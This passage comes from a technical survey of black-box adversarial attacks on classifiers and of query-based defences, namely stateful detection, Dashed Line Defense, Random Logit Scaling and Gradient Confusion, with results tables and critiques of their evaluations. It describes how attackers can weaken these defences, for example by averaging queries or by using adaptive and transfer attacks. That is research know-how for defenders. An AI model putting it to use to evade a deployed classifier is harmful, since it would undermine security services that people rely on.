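| Phishing, random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.805 |
| UNSW-NB15, XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.806 |
| UNSW-NB15, random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.184 | 0.844 |
| NF-ToN-IoT, XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.516 |
| NF-ToN-IoT, random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.482 | 0.517 |
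| HIKARI-2021, XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.894 |
| HIKARI-2021, random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.492 | 0.619 |

A tester who used only ZOO would conclude that XGBoost was almost perfectly robust on three of the four collections. ZOO did not fail for lack of queries. On the phishing data it made 980 queries per budget, compared with 150 for Square Attack, and ten times as many steps did not help it against XGBoost. Rajhans and Khawarev conclude that the failure is intrinsic to piecewise-constant scores. However, they varied only the number of measurements and not the size of the finite difference, so ZOO might do better with larger differences. HopSkipJump also did poorly, possibly because it had only 20 samples per round for eight rounds.

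The attacks could change every feature independently, which real attackers often cannot do. A phisher controls most of a phishing page's address, but the number of packets in a network connection constrains the number of bytes, so some of the altered traffic records could never occur.

On the phishing data, retraining XGBoost on examples from Square Attack raised its average accuracy under that attack from 0.372 to 0.755 and lowered its clean accuracy by only 0.001. The same method made the random forest slightly less robust on those data.

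A gradient attack can also fail on such data because of its settings. On a small neural network for detecting phishing addresses, average accuracy was 0.725 under PGD and 0.610 under FGSM. PGD took ten steps of 0.01, so it could change each feature by at most 0.10, a third of the largest budget. With steps of 0.05 or more, it beat FGSM.

### Detecting repeated queries

Query attacks submit many similar images, which a service can look for. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes a detector that stores each user's recent queries and measures the average distance from each new query to its nearest neighbours among them. If that distance is too small, the service closes the account. The detector measures distance with a neural network trained to give similar images similar codes, because a slight rotation can greatly change the pixel-by-pixel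 distance.

This defence leaves the classifier unchanged but makes attacks harder to carry out. Chen, Carlini and Wagner measure its strength by the number of accounts an attacker must open, each of which might require a credit card or phone number. They report that it easily detected existing attacks and withstood attackers who disguised their queries. It cannot detect a transfer attack prepared entirely offline.

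They set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images. At that rate, a service with 10 million legitimate queries a day would raise 10,000 false alarms daily, and they acknowledge that practical use may require a lower rate. Their results also may not apply to newer attacks that need only a few dozen queries and so give the detector fewer similar images to compare. Researchers were still proposing new detectors of this kind in 2025.

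### Altering the returned scores

A service can also return misleading scores while leaving the top label unchanged. This preserves accuracy, but it makes the classifier no more robust because every adversarial example still works. An attacker can ignore the scores and use HopSkipJump or a transfer attack, so altered scores cannot protect a classifier better than returning no scores at all. They can still force an attacker to use thousands of queries instead of dozens, while giving honest users some information about confidence.

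Three defences from 2026 work this way. The Dashed Line Defense (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) changes the reported lead of the top class over the runner-up. The reported lead jumps between two lines, one that rises with the true lead and one that falls. With the published settings, a true lead of 4.0 is reported as 0.6, 3.9 as 4.53, and 3.8 as 0.66. An attack that has reached 4.0 would therefore reject both improvements, since each is reported as a larger lead.

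Fu and colleagues tested the defence with Square Attack on 1,000 ImageNet images, with a budget of 0.05 and up to 2,500 queries. They also tried adaptive versions of the attack. The most successful one against their defence used simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a change that looks worse. The table shows accuracy under attack.

| Network | No defence, standard attack | No defence, annealing | Defended, standard attack | Defended, annealing |
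|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50 | 1.6% | 58.1% | 72.3% | 60.9% |
| RegNet-Y | 3.1% | 61.5% | 76.4% | 66.3% |
| MaxViT-T | 15.1% | 78.0% | 91.0% | 81.4% |

The defence clearly disrupts the standard attack. The evidence that it works against adaptive attackers is much weaker, because annealing performs badly even without a defence. The published formula gives every lead a different reported value, so the protection depends on keeping the formula's constants secret.

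*Random Logit Scaling* multiplies all the scores by a new random factor for each query. In a two-class problem with probabilities of 70% and 30%, a factor of 0.5 changes the first to 60% and a factor of 3 changes it to 93%. An attacker therefore cannot easily tell whether a change in probability came from the image or from the factor. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, factors between 0.5 and 1,000 reduced Square Attack's success rate from 100% to 43% and NES's from 99% to 73%. The tests also covered three other main attacks and one that changes only a few pixels. The scaling makes the model's confidence less reliable, raising the average calibration error from 2.7% to 4.5%.

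Averaging over several queries per step weakens this defence, raising Square Attack's success rate from 36–40% with one query to 62–76% with 25 to 100. The tests did not include a loss that is unaffected by scaling, such as the DLR loss in AutoAttack, so they may overstate the protection when a service returns all its scores.

The third defence uses no randomness, so averaging does not remove its effect. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) uses the network's own gradients to choose probabilities that imply a misleading direction of attack. This makes each prediction take about 15% longer and distorts the probabilities more than *Random Logit Scaling* does. On ImageNet, the absolute changes to an image's probabilities add up to 0.58 on average, compared with 0.33 for that defence.

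Javeri and colleagues tested four attacks with at most 1,000 queries per image. Square Attack's success rate fell from 99.4% to 30.7% on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 and from 97.9% to 33.8% on an ImageNet vision transformer. Two adaptive versions did worse than the standard attack on the transformer, succeeding on 24.0% and 30.1% of images, so these results provide little evidence about how well a capable adaptive attacker would do.

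Their explanation for the defence's success is also incomplete. Over ten attack runs on CIFAR-10, the direction implied by the altered scores was on average 25 to 28 degrees from the true one. A direction less than 90 degrees off still leads towards an error if the steps are small enough. By comparison, an NES estimate from 100 queries on a CIFAR-10 image is typically about 82 degrees off. Some other effect of the altered scores, such as sudden jumps between similar images, probably accounts for much of the protection.
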